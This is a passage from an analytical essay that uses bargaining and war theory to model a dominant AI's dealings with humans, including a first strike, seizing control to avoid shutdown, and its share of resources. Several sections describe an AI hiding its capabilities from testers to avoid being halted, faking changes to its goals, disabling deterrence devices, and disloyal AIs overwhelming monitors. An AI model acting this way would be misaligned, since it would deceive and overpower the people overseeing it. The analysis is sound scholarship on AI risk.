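The textbook width of the bargaining range, a + c, correctly measures how much humans can overestimate their chance of winning before a deal becomes impossible. If they put that chance at q, they will accept any share of at least q − c, and the AI will concede up to 1 − p + a. An acceptable division therefore exists as long as q exceeds their true chance, 1 − p, by no more than a + c. In Wei Dai's example they overestimate their chance by 0.49, so they would still settle if they thought a war would cost them at least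 0.489.

Fear of losses could therefore offset a lot of overconfidence about winning, but people who overestimate their chances are likely to underestimate their losses too.

Barnett doubted that human irrationality made war the likely outcome. He replied that humans are already irrational, yet the vast majority are not in a war zone at any given time. He saw no reason why war should become more likely if a rational party replaced one of two irrational ones. Wei Dai answered that people have far more evidence about wars between humans, so they are more likely to hold wildly mistaken beliefs about a war with AIs. Wei Dai's argument seems stronger for a dominant AI. Even an AI that reasons perfectly cannot accept a demand above its ceiling, and when the ceiling is 0.011, a modest human error is enough to produce such a demand.

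Threats from the AI might not correct human beliefs. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016), a book on why the United States struggles to coerce weak states, that a threat is less convincing when the government making it would lose little by attacking. Such a threat does not show much determination, so a weak opponent may doubt that the government would persist if the fighting became difficult.

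This applies to AI only in part. A dominant AI could win a war with little loss to itself, so it would need little determination to see it through. Humans might still learn nothing from its threats, since a bluffing AI could make them just as easily. A demonstration, such as shutting down a country's power grid for an hour, would be harder to fake, but it might also reveal how the AI planned to attack.

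### Experiments with unequal sides

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), a working paper published in a journal in 2017, provides some evidence on how people bargain from a weak position. In its experiment, 288 students in Munich played 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round, two players had to divide a prize of 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If they failed to agree, they fought for it by buying effort, and each player's chance of winning equaled that player's share of the total effort.

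One player paid less for each unit of effort than the other. The difference was small in half of the groups (4 points against 5) and large in the other half (2 against 7). The large difference should give the stronger player a 7/9 chance of winning. Some pairs bargained by accepting or rejecting a fixed proposal that divided the prize according to strength. In other pairs, both players named a demand at the same time and fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

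| How players bargained | Conflict when nearly equal | Conflict when very unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a fixed proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Naming their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Inequality made no significant difference to the rate of conflict when the proposal was fixed, but doubled it when players chose their own demands. Experience did not seem to help in that second case, the only one of the four conditions where conflict did not decline slightly in later rounds.

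Part of the explanation is probably that people like to split things equally. When players are nearly equal, both do better with an equal split than with a fight. In the very unequal pairs, the stronger player could expect about 333 points from a fight, so should refuse half the prize, which is about 275. Players then have no obvious number to agree on. Humans bargaining with a dominant AI would face a worse version of this problem. If the ceiling on their share is 0.002, an equal split, a share that keeps everyone at their present standard of living, and most other divisions people might consider fair could all be far above it.

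The weaker player was more likely to reject a fixed proposal. In the very unequal pairs, rejecting it meant giving up 122 points for a fight with an expected value of about 27. Herbst and colleagues compare this to what biologists call the desperado effect, in which an animal that would always lose by giving in may take a poor chance of coming out ahead. Some people might well respond the same way to an AI that offered them a thousandth of the stake.

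The experiment still differs greatly from a war with a dominant AI. A stronger player with a 7/9 chance of winning loses two times in nine, and fighting should cost that player about 17 percent of the prize, so neither 1 − p nor a is close to zero. The weaker players also risked only about two euros. In the one-demand model, people with so little to lose should take some risks, but the same people might be much more careful if a fight could kill them. The result most likely to carry over is that weak parties struggle to work out how little a strong one will concede, since this concerns human reasoning and not the size of the prize.

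Other experiments suggest that the procedure matters as much as the inequality. Herbst and colleagues cite a study by Sieberg and others in which players made alternating offers, and a lottery decided the outcome if they failed to agree. The study found no clear link between unequal power and early agreement. In an experiment by Sheremeta and others, giving players the option of settling by a random draw reduced conflict even between very unequal opponents. Both results are mildly encouraging, although an AI would have to be willing to follow the procedure.

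The closest laboratory parallel to a dominant AI may be an experiment by Abbink and others (2019). Both players could buy weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike the other, which destroyed almost all of the victim's ability to earn and removed any chance of retaliation. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace, and mutually beneficial trade made an attack less likely. Humans could not count on a balance of power with a dominant AI, and they would have mutually beneficial trade only as long as the AI gained more from their work than it spent on living with them.

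## Whether a settlement holds as the AI grows stronger

In all the settlements described so far, the two sides agree once and then keep to the terms. But a dominant AI could reopen a settlement whenever it liked, and no court could stop it. If its chance of winning has risen since the signing, or its cost of war has fallen, it can demand new terms and attack if humans refuse. Humans can therefore count on no more than the ceiling at each later date, whatever they signed.

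Suppose p = 0.8 and a = 0.05 today, so the ceiling on the human share is 0.25, and the two sides agree on 0.2. A few years later, p = 0.95 and a = 0.02. The ceiling is now 0.07, and the AI would do better to fight than to keep honouring the agreement. Humans would have to give back at least 0.13 to keep the peace. If p then rises to 0.999 and a falls to 0.001, the ceiling drops to 0.002. A generous deal therefore lasts only while p stays well below 1 or a stays large. Both sides can see this when they sign.

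### Why humans might strike early

Suppose the stake pays 1 in every period, and let δ again be the value of a payoff next period relative to one now, this time for both sides. Owning the stake forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9. The winner of a war keeps the stake for good. The AI would win a war today with probability p, and from the next period on it would win for certain and at no cost.

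For the moment, let c be the humans' loss from war in units of one period's stake. Humans who fight now expect

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c.

Humans who keep the peace get at most 1, which is everything the stake yields this period. The AI can give them all of that now, but they can't rely on any promise about later periods, because by then it can take the stake without losing anything.

With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, war is worth 2 − c to humans, so they fight if c is below 1. With p = 0.95, war is worth only 0.5 − c. The AI can always match that by giving them half of this period's stake, so they never need to fight.

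The whole future is worth 10 here, so a loss of 1 is a tenth of the stake. When c is expressed as a fraction of the stake, as in earlier sections, humans strike if c is less than δ − p.

| AI's chance of winning today (p) | Humans strike at δ = 0.9 if c is below | Humans strike at δ = 0.99 if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | Never | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | Never | 0.04 |
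| 0.99 | Never | Never |

Humans are therefore most likely to start a war before the AI is dominant. Once p reaches δ, they gain nothing by fighting, so they submit.

The size of δ depends partly on how soon the AI will become dominant. For people who value each year at 0.95 of the year before, δ = 0.9 means dominance is about two years away. If it were a few weeks away, δ would be close to 1 and a strike would look more attractive.

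The value of c depends on what humans expect the AI to do once it has won. War would add almost nothing to the losses of people who expect the AI to kill them anyway, so they have the most reason to attack it early.

### How fast power has to shift

Fearon objected to the usual story about rising powers on the grounds that a rising state can offer concessions while it is still weak. The calculation above shows the limit of those concessions. The AI can offer at most this period's stake plus whatever humans could still force it to give later. If that total is worth less to humans than a war, they fight.

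Powell turns this into a general condition. War follows when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In the notation used here, with p′ and a′ for the AI's chance of winning and its cost of war next period, humans strike if

δp′ − p > c + δa′.

With p′ = 1 and a′ = 0, this reduces to the rule in the table. If war would still cost the AI 0.05 next period (a′ = 0.05), humans could expect to keep something later, so they would strike in fewer cases. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, they would strike only if c were below 0.055, compared with 0.1 when a′ = 0.

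In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction d of the stake, both now and later. Very patient sides then fight if the rise in the AI's chance of winning over a single period, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, the AI's chance has to rise by more than 1/9, or about 11 percentage points, in a single period before they fight.

A slow rise in the AI's strength is much safer than a sudden one. Suppose δ = 0.99, the AI loses nothing by fighting, and p rises from 0.8 to 1. If p rises in one jump, humans strike whenever c is below 0.19. If it rises in ten steps of 0.02, they strike at the first step only if c is below about 0.012, and the threshold falls further at each later step. Humans who would lose even a fiftieth of the stake by fighting would therefore never strike during the slow rise, although they would end up just as powerless.

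Leaders' own interests can make war more likely. In one of Powell's models, a government that settles may lose office, while a victory would help it stay. Suppose humans have a 20 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a tenth of the stake. Whoever governs gets three quarters of what humans hold, and the opposition gets the rest. The government has a 30 percent chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It will refuse any settlement that gives humans less than about 31.5 percent of the stake, but the AI would concede at most 28 percent, so they cannot settle. If humans had only a 5 percent chance of winning, the government would accept about 8 percent and the AI would concede up to 14.5 percent, so a settlement would be possible.

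States consider preventive war, though they don't always start one. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost too much. If it did, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment, but the United States did not start one.

### An AI that expects to be attacked

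An AI that is growing stronger would normally prefer to wait. But if it expects humans to attack, waiting is dangerous, and it may attack first even though it would prefer peace.

Suppose δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, but whichever side attacks first raises its chance of winning by 0.05. Humans would lose c = 0.12 from fighting a war, and the AI would lose nothing from it. Payoffs below are fractions of the whole future stake.

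| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, with humans getting all of this period's stake | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Humans attack first | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| The AI attacks first | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Humans would rather attack than accept the best peace on offer. The AI knows this, so it attacks first and gets 0.85 instead of the 0.75 it would get if humans attacked first. Both sides do worse than they would have in peace. Without the advantage of surprise, humans would have expected only 0.08 from war and would have kept the peace.

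Powell treats surprise as another kind of shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked first lowers it by f, and war destroys a fraction d of the stake, then no division satisfies both sides when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. When war destroys only a fiftieth of the stake, a value of f just over one percentage point is enough to rule out a settlement.

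*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models only the AI's decision. In each period it runs, the AI gets a payoff of 1, and humans permanently shut it down with probability s. It can instead seize control, which always works and ends the risk of shutdown, but it loses that period's payoff and a further one-time amount C. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)) to the AI, and seizing control is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C.

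An AI with δ = 0.99 that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown each period (s = 0.01) gets about 50 from cooperating and 99 − C from seizing control. It therefore attacks if C is below about 49, nearly half of the most it could ever earn. With δ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown, it attacks if C is below about 3.7. If the AI loses only one period's payoff by seizing control (C = 0) and s = 0.01, it attacks whenever δ is above about 0.91.

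These numbers look alarming mainly because the AI loses so much under peace in the model. With δ = 0.99, an AI that nobody could shut down would earn 100. A 1 percent risk of shutdown in every period cuts that by about half, so the previous section's k is about 0.5.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless the AI would be worse off if it seized control, because otherwise rational humans would foresee the danger and shut it down first. The argument is informal, and its conclusion is too strong when the AI would neither gain nor lose by seizing control. Mutual trust is still an equilibrium in that case, because neither side would do better by abandoning it.

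A more serious weakness is that the model fixes s, so the two sides can't bargain over it. If C = 1 and δ = 0.99, the AI would keep the peace once humans cut the risk of shutdown to about one in 5,000 per period. Humans could avoid the war if they could commit to that limit, so the conflict comes partly from their inability to make a binding promise.

Saklakov also assumes that the AI is already as strong as it will ever be, and acknowledges in a note that waiting might be better for an AI that is still growing stronger. Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of success now and would be certain of success next period, with C = 0, δ = 0.99 and s = 0.01. Its expected payoff would be about 79 if it attacked now and about 98 if it waited one period. The model therefore fits an AI that fears imminent shutdown better than one whose power is still rising.

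### Halting development instead of fighting

Humans may be able to prevent an AI from becoming dominant without a war if they can stop making it stronger. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. Halting keeps the existing agreement in place. Otherwise, the two sides make a new agreement that reflects the AI's new strength. Humans halt if the new agreement would give them less than the old one. They are more likely to halt the more independence and bargaining power the AI would gain.

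Halting the AI's growth can leave both sides worse off. Suppose humans get 0.3 of an economy of size 1, and the AI gets the other 0.7. A stronger AI would make the economy ten times as large but leave humans only a hundredth of it, or 0.1, so they halt its growth. If humans could instead get a twentieth of the larger economy, they would have 0.5 and the AI would have 9.5. Mohseni proves that this kind of waste does not occur if the AI can commit in advance to its later terms.

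An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to commit. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. When the later AI needs nothing from humans and has all the bargaining power, humans let the transition go ahead only if α is high enough. The threshold depends on how much the AI's goal gains from an extra unit of resources compared with humans. If the AI's goal gains nine times as much, α must be at least 0.9, and if it gains 99 times as much, at least 0.99. In one of Mohseni's examples, a moderate amount of care makes humans halt the transition more often, because they do well under the first agreement and have more to lose by moving on.

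Mohseni assumes that humans can halt. But a halt may deprive the AI of most of its future, so it has a reason to resist, and when p is already high, an attempted halt could start a war.

The AI could also hide how capable it is. Mohseni considers a case where highly capable AIs are not too common and humans would halt one if they recognised it. Such an AI hides its capability if it gives up less than (1 − η)V by hiding, where V is the value to it of continuing and η is the chance that testers catch it. If V = 5 and testers catch half of all attempts, the AI hides whenever doing so means giving up less than 2.5. Every highly capable AI then hides, including those that care about humans, so testers learn nothing about capability from the results, and hiding is no evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule that halts development on the basis of capability alone.

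This weakens the early-strike calculation, which depends on humans knowing accurately both p and the date when the AI would become dominant. Without this knowledge, humans might miss the period in which a strike made sense, or attack an AI that was no threat.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

History offers some evidence on how weak parties respond to demands from much stronger ones. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. "Compellent" threats aim to change the existing situation, whereas deterrent threats aim to preserve it. Sechser counted only explicit demands for a material change, such as giving up land, and left out threats between states already at war.

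States usually make such threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail, as Sechser noted in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). He proposes that giving in damages the target's reputation by showing others that it will yield under pressure, and they may then demand more. A strong state that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, and even a target that cared about its reputation would accept. Sechser argues that military strength makes states more likely to underestimate this damage, so they ask for too much.

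For example, suppose a weak state would lose 0.1 by refusing a demand for 0.08. Considered alone, the demand is worth accepting. But if giving in would also lose the state 0.05 through later demands, it would lose 0.13 in total by accepting, so it refuses. It would have accepted any demand below 0.05.

Sechser illustrates this with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. According to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021), Stalin told a Finnish delegation in October that the border had to move to within 20 miles of Viipuri and that Finland had to destroy its fortifications on the Karelian Isthmus. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, fully expected the Finns to accept. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded at the end of November. Destroying the fortifications would have left Finland less able to resist the next demand, so it would have lost more than land by conceding.

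Sechser argues, in a talk described in the Belfer Center's *Commitment Problems and Compellent Threats*, that major powers cannot commit to future restraint and that weak states may therefore resist even moderate demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, similarly hold that coercion needs both a believable threat to punish refusal and a believable assurance of restraint if the target complies. A dominant AI could easily make the threat believable, but it would have nothing to back up the assurance.

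Weak states may refuse for reasons other than reputation. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, which covers thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, attributes many refusals to the weak state's fear for its survival. A state should refuse a demand that would destroy it even if it expects no further demands. Some of the failed threats in Sechser's data may also be ones that the stronger side wanted to fail. He mentions Austria's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia, which Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would reject, but he keeps such cases because the target could not have been sure of the stronger side's intent at the time.

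Resisting can also be a poor way to protect a reputation. Treisman (2004) shows that if fighting uses up the means of enforcement, refusing to appease one opponent can weaken deterrence against the next. If humans have only one good way of hurting an AI, they might be wise not to use it in the first dispute.

Reputation therefore matters most before the AI becomes dominant. If the AI loses a twentieth of the stake in each fight, a reputation for fighting back could deter many small demands. Once that loss is near zero, the AI has no reason to avoid people who always fight, so their reputation no longer protects them.

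### Giving way a little at a time

Humans might hand over everything without ever reaching a point where fighting makes sense. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that provides military strength. Each concession makes the stronger state more likely to win a war and so able to demand more. The stronger state asks each time for just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between accepting and fighting, and the weaker state never fights as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power.

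Suppose an AI starts with half the stake and its chance of winning a war always equals its share, with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The AI can raise its share by 0.03 each period, reaching 0.68 in the sixth. By then war is worth so little to humans that the AI can take 0.80 in the seventh period and everything in the eighth. Humans would not have done better by fighting in any of these periods.

Humans could plausibly lose control peacefully in this way, by conceding chip factories, power stations and military systems instead of territory. But a concession that suddenly changes the balance of power, such as giving the AI command of a country's weapons, could lead to war. Powell finds that if war destroys a fraction d of the stake, the AI's chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war. At d = 0.1 the threshold is 1/9, so humans might refuse to hand over the weapons even after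 conceding much else.

### Promises made while humans still have leverage

An AI that is not yet dominant has good reason to want humans to believe its promises. Suppose again that δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, with c = 0.05 and no cost of war to the AI. War is worth 0.15 to humans, more than the 0.1 they can get if the AI gives them everything for one period. A binding promise of 0.15 in every period would prevent humans from striking and leave the AI with 0.85, whereas it expects only 0.8 from a war.

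One period later, however, the AI could take back the 0.15 for nothing. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost at least that much. If b is the extra loss it would suffer from breaking its word, the largest share it will go on honouring is

1 − p + a + b.

For a fully dominant AI, b is all that remains.

Some of b could come from other AIs. An AI that needed to make agreements with them might lose 0.15 of the stake if they stopped trusting it. But this would happen only if they saw a broken promise to helpless humans as evidence of how it would treat them, and they might well not.

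Mohseni recommends arranging commitments while humans can still halt the AI's development, because a later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater power. This is sound advice for getting better terms, since humans can demand more when they have more to threaten, but signing early doesn't increase b. Mohseni also warns that the arrangement must bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

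### Devices that destroy part of the stake

Humans could try to create b directly with a device that automatically destroys resources if the AI breaks the deal. If the device would destroy a fifth of the stake, the AI would concede up to 0.2, even if it were certain to win (p = 1) and would lose nothing else by fighting.

The AI's obvious response is to disable the device before attacking. If it has a 95 percent chance of doing so, its expected loss from breaking the deal falls to 0.01. The device might also go off by accident. A 2 percent chance of this gives the AI an expected loss of 0.004 if it keeps the peace, which lowers the ceiling to 0.006. If the AI improves until it has a 99 percent chance of disabling the device, its expected loss is 0.002 from attacking and 0.004 from keeping the peace. It would then rather attack, even if humans asked for nothing.

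Such a device therefore has to get harder to disable as the AI gets better at disabling it. It also has to destroy the same fraction of the stake as the stake grows, and humans would need to survive its use. They would have to install it early, because an AI that was already certain of winning at no cost would attack rather than agree to it.

### Agreements that AIs could enforce

AI systems might be able to make agreements that states cannot. Rival states struggle to rely on each other's promises because no higher authority can punish a breach, and they have never trusted any shared body to hold enough weapons to do so. They might give that power to an AI that reliably followed fixed rules. AIs could also check on each other in ways that governments can't, such as inspecting each other's internal parameters or jointly training a successor to carry out the deal. These checks could be imperfect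 as long as the deal still left everyone better off than the alternative would.

This idea is promising for parties that can still hurt each other, such as two countries with equally capable AIs, but it helps less when humans face a dominant AI. If the enforcer can punish that AI, the AI could lose a lot by going to war, so a is not near zero. If the enforcer can't punish it, nothing enforces the agreement. An AI already sure of winning would also have no reason to help set up an enforcer, so humans would need one in place beforehand.

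Mohseni points out that if another AI enforces the rules, humans depend on whether that AI cares about them. Enforcement by a population of AIs could fail too. Suppose loyal AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans, while disloyal ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors catch a disloyal AI 40 percent of the time and confiscate half of its resources, so it loses a fifth of its resources on average. That is more than the tenth it saves, so disloyal AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, each disloyal AI also weakens the monitoring. In Mohseni's model, once more than half of the AIs are disloyal, they outgrow the loyal ones and take over the population.

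The AI could instead change its own goals so that it wants to keep the deal. Mohseni counts a constraint inside the AI as a form of alignment. Changing the AI's goals is the only one of these remedies that would still work with p = 1 and a = 0, because it doesn't rely on punishment. An AI that is growing stronger might accept such a change to avoid an early strike, but an AI that planned to cheat would try to fake the change.

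In the example with p = 0.8 and c = 0.05, an honest AI would offer at most all of this period's stake and a ninth of the stake in every later period. This offer is worth 0.2 to humans if the constraint is real and 0.1 if it is fake. Since war is worth 0.15 to them, they should accept only if they think the constraint is at least 50% likely to be real.

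## What a very small share would be worth to humans

A dominant AI would promise humans very little, even if it kept its promises. The ceilings on what it would promise have come out at fractions like a fiftieth or a thousandth of the stake. Some optimists reply that this would be plenty, because a superintelligent AI could eventually use the matter and energy of a huge number of stars, and a tiny fraction of that might make humans richer than they have ever been.

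### A tiny fraction of everything

Let S be the absolute size of the stake, measured in Earths, where one Earth means all of the planet's resources. Let C be the AI's absolute cost of fighting, so that a = C/S. Multiplying the basic ceiling, 1 − p + a, by S gives the most the AI would concede in absolute terms:

(1 − p)S + C.

Suppose S is a trillion Earths (10¹²) and humans have a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The AI would then concede up to 1,000 Earths to avoid the risk of defeat. If humans have no chance of winning, the first term disappears and the AI would concede at most C, however large S is. For example, if humans could destroy a tenth of an Earth before they lost, they could get at most a tenth of an Earth.

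The first term is worth this much only if "victory" means that the AI permanently loses the entire stake. Some humans surviving in bunkers would not count, nor would driving the AI off Earth while it keeps bases elsewhere. If the AI could lose at most Earth, a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss would be worth a billionth of an Earth. If a defeated AI would recover from a hidden backup 999 times out of 1,000, the human chance of victory in the example would be worth one Earth instead of 1,000. Humans don't need to want the distant stars themselves, since the ceiling depends only on what the AI would lose.

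The AI may also be able to deal with such a small risk using fewer resources than a concession would take. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In the example, a trillionth of the stake is one Earth. If the AI could cut the human chance of victory to one in a trillion by spending one Earth on defences before attacking, it would expect to lose about two Earths by fighting, plus C, and would have no reason to concede 1,000 Earths.

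### What people need while the AI is still on Earth

Barnett has suggested that humans might still be well off with as little as 0.01 percent of the total, although this is not his central estimate of what they would get. If the total were a trillion Earths, 0.01 percent would be 100 million Earths. A critic replied that the resources humans control would matter most to an expanding AI very early on, when humans could least do without them.

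The universe is expanding, so an AI that wants as much of it as possible permanently loses some whenever it delays. Its first priority might be to build power plants and launch sites as fast as it can. Reserving land to grow food for people and limiting pollution to keep them healthy could slow this down.

The critic used land to show how little 0.01 percent would be at this stage. Bangladesh is by far the most crowded of the large countries, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre. The critic calculated that humanity would need over 5 percent of the world's land to live at that density. The figure should be slightly lower, because 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometres, which is about 4 percent of all land (though over 5 percent of habitable land). A 0.01 percent share of all land is about 15,000 square kilometres, which at the same density would hold 19 million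 people, or about one in every 420 now alive.

Even 4 percent is probably too little for a decent life. Bangladesh grows much of its own food, so its density allows for farming as well as housing, but its soil is unusually fertile and most of its people are poor. Farming now takes up 34 percent of the world's land, and the critic expected that reducing this would take many years. More than 6.5 billion people live on less than $30 a day, so a settlement that preserved everyone's present standard of living would leave most people poor by Western standards.

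Barnett and the critic could both be right, because they are taking percentages of different totals. A ten-thousandth of everything the AI will ever own might be a fortune, but the same share of what exists today would leave nearly everyone to starve. Humans could try to trade most of their future wealth for food and land now. However, a dominant AI would not expect to have to honour their claim to that wealth, so it would not give them anything for it.

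### The smallest share on which humans could survive

Let m be the smallest share on which humans could survive. An AI that is sure to win will agree to a settlement they can survive only if

m + k ≤ a + g,

where k is its cost of keeping the peace, a is its cost of war and g is the output it would lose without human help.

If Earth is the whole stake, m is 0.04 (the land figure), and the AI loses nothing by keeping peace and needs no human help, then humans could survive a settlement only if the AI would lose at least 4% of the planet's resources by going to war. The critic doubted that humans could credibly threaten a loss that large. An AI could spread dangerous pathogens or destroy food supplies using far fewer resources than it would need to support everyone. And if it had already spread too widely for humans to switch it off, even sabotage with every nuclear weapon on Earth might not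 do enough damage.

The test looks easier to pass when the stake is everything the AI will eventually own. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably give up well under a billionth of its long-run resources by doing so. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would require more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might require around a trillionth.

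A billionth of a trillion Earths is 1,000 Earths, far more than humans could destroy. But most of what the AI would lose by supporting humans is time, and a war could delay it too. (Delay belongs in k, not m, but the test adds them together.) Suppose the AI loses nothing except time. It should prefer peace if supporting humans would set it back three weeks and defeating them would set it back five, but war if it could defeat them in an afternoon. As in the earlier case of delay, the size of the stake makes no difference.

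A survival minimum can also eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose m = 0.04, p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, so the AI would concede at most 0.02. Humans would die on any share the AI would accept, but would have a 1 percent chance of living if they fought. They should therefore fight, even though they would almost certainly lose. This is consistent with Fearon, who assumed that neither side is risk-seeking. Humans are risk-seeking below m, just as people who need a certain amount of food to live would rather gamble for all of it than be sure of half.

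A lottery would solve this problem if both sides honoured the result. The AI could offer one in which humans get 0.04 half of the time and nothing otherwise. The AI would give up 0.02 on average, no more than it would lose in a war, and humans would have a 50 percent chance of surviving instead of 1 percent.

The size of m depends on how many people have to live on it, so a share of 0.02 could keep half of humanity alive. At the density of Bangladesh, 10,000 people would need less than eight square kilometres. If an AI gave humans only that much land, they would not go extinct, but nearly everyone alive today would die.

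### Four standards of protection

Someone who says a settlement would protect humans might mean that humans would be better off than after a war, that they would survive, that they would be at least as well off as before AI, or that they would get a fair share. The table gives the smallest human share that meets each standard in one example. As before, the stake is Earth and the survival minimum for everyone now alive is 0.04. An equal division counts as fair. The AI is sure to win a war, and it has made resources ten times as productive, so a tenth of them would restore the pre-AI standard of living.

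| Standard | Smallest human share that meets it |
|---|---|
| No worse than a war | 0 |
| Everyone survives | 0.04 |
| As well off as before AI | 0.1 |
| Equal division between humans and the AI | 0.5 |

If the AI would lose a twentieth of the stake in a war, its best offer would meet only the first two standards, and if it would lose a thousandth, only the first. The bargaining model predicts a settlement that meets the first standard, but whether the settlement meets any others depends on the numbers.

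Equal division is only one idea of fairness. Dividing the stake by head could give humans almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how many AIs there are and whether copies count separately. Another method would divide only the gains from AI. Humans would first get the 0.1 that restores their old position, then half of the remaining 0.9, for a total of 0.55. Mohseni instead uses the pre-AI baseline because he is testing the hope that AI will leave people better off. He does not claim that this is the right standard, and he notes that using fair division would change the assessment of some outcomes.

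Mohseni's main distinction is between this baseline and the disagreement payoff, which is what humans would get if bargaining failed. The baseline is again about 0.63 on Mohseni's scale. Suppose that if bargaining broke down, humans would lose 60 percent of that, leaving them with 0.25, and the AI would lose a twentieth of the stake. If they instead agree that humans get 0.04 of the stake, humans have a payoff of 0.33 rather than 0.25, and the AI keeps 0.96 of the stake rather than 0.95. Both sides prefer this to a fight. The deal is also efficient, since neither side could do better without making the other worse off, but it leaves humans with about half the payoff they had before AI.

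In bargaining theory, humans could accept a deal that leaves them worse off than they were before the AI existed, because each side compares an offer with the result of refusing it, not with its past. Biologists, by contrast, call a relationship between two species a mutualism if each does better than it would without the other.

Some very unequal biological partnerships have lasted, but Mohseni finds little comfort in them. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, survive inside their hosts, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, and the host now controls the mitochondria. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion altogether after it acquired another way to do the work for which it had needed one. Domesticated animals survive because people control their breeding. Human survival on similar terms would meet the second standard, but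 people who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid that outcome.

Humans might keep their old standard of living without any deal if the AI left them alone. Barnett has argued that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing from failed bargaining if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI that could outbid people for land and energy would leave them with less to live on, even if it never attacked them and everyone respected property rights.

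### Whether a low price is a reason to pay it

If the AI cared about humans even slightly, it might give them more than they could win by bargaining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has argued that we can't expect an AI to spare humans just because it would lose little by doing so. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It could leave a gap that kept Earth in sunlight and lose less than a billionth of its energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but would have no reason to give it to a stranger.

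This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the size of the solar system that an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone, but it is not evidence that the AI would be indifferent. One reader objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader said Yudkowsky had already dealt with this in an earlier version that used Bill Gates as the example. Gates gives money to charity, but for his own purposes and not to any particular stranger.

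Christiano thinks humans would have a better claim than a stranger, because they created the AI and it has dealt with them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he notes that people would willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, even a very weak preference could decide whether it did so. But an AI might also slightly prefer not to have humans around.

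Redwood Research estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could be the AI's own or come from others, such as aliens willing to offer the AI something in return for keeping humans alive. A reader who accepted the general argument put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that an AI that had learned to care about humans themselves would be so close to what its developers intended that it probably wouldn't have taken over. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody has built such an AI.

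A small motive might also fail to save people. Redwood Research gives several reasons:

- The AI might be impatient enough that a month's delay seems expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, so that any AI that slowed down for humans would lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the others.
- The AI might never get around to it, as large human organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

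Such reasons have an estimated 20 percent chance of applying, which leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people from the AI's industrial expansion. People could still die in the takeover itself, because an AI that cared only slightly about them might kill billions if this made victory more certain. Overall, if an AI takes over, the estimated chance of human extinction is 25 percent, and the expected death toll is about half of all people.

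These numbers exclude cases in which the AI gets its power through deals with humans that it mostly keeps, so they estimate what humans could expect without a settlement. They also suggest how care and bargaining might work together. Suppose humans need 0.0004 of the stake to live, and the AI would lose 0.0001 by fighting a war. An AI indifferent to their survival would concede at most 0.0001, and humans would die. If the AI would instead give up as much as 0.001 to keep them alive, it would support them even after defeating them, so war would leave it with only 0.9995. It would therefore concede up to 0.0005 to avoid war, which is the 0.0004 it would give humans anyway because it cares about their survival, plus the 0.0001 it would lose by fighting.

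### How much care would be enough

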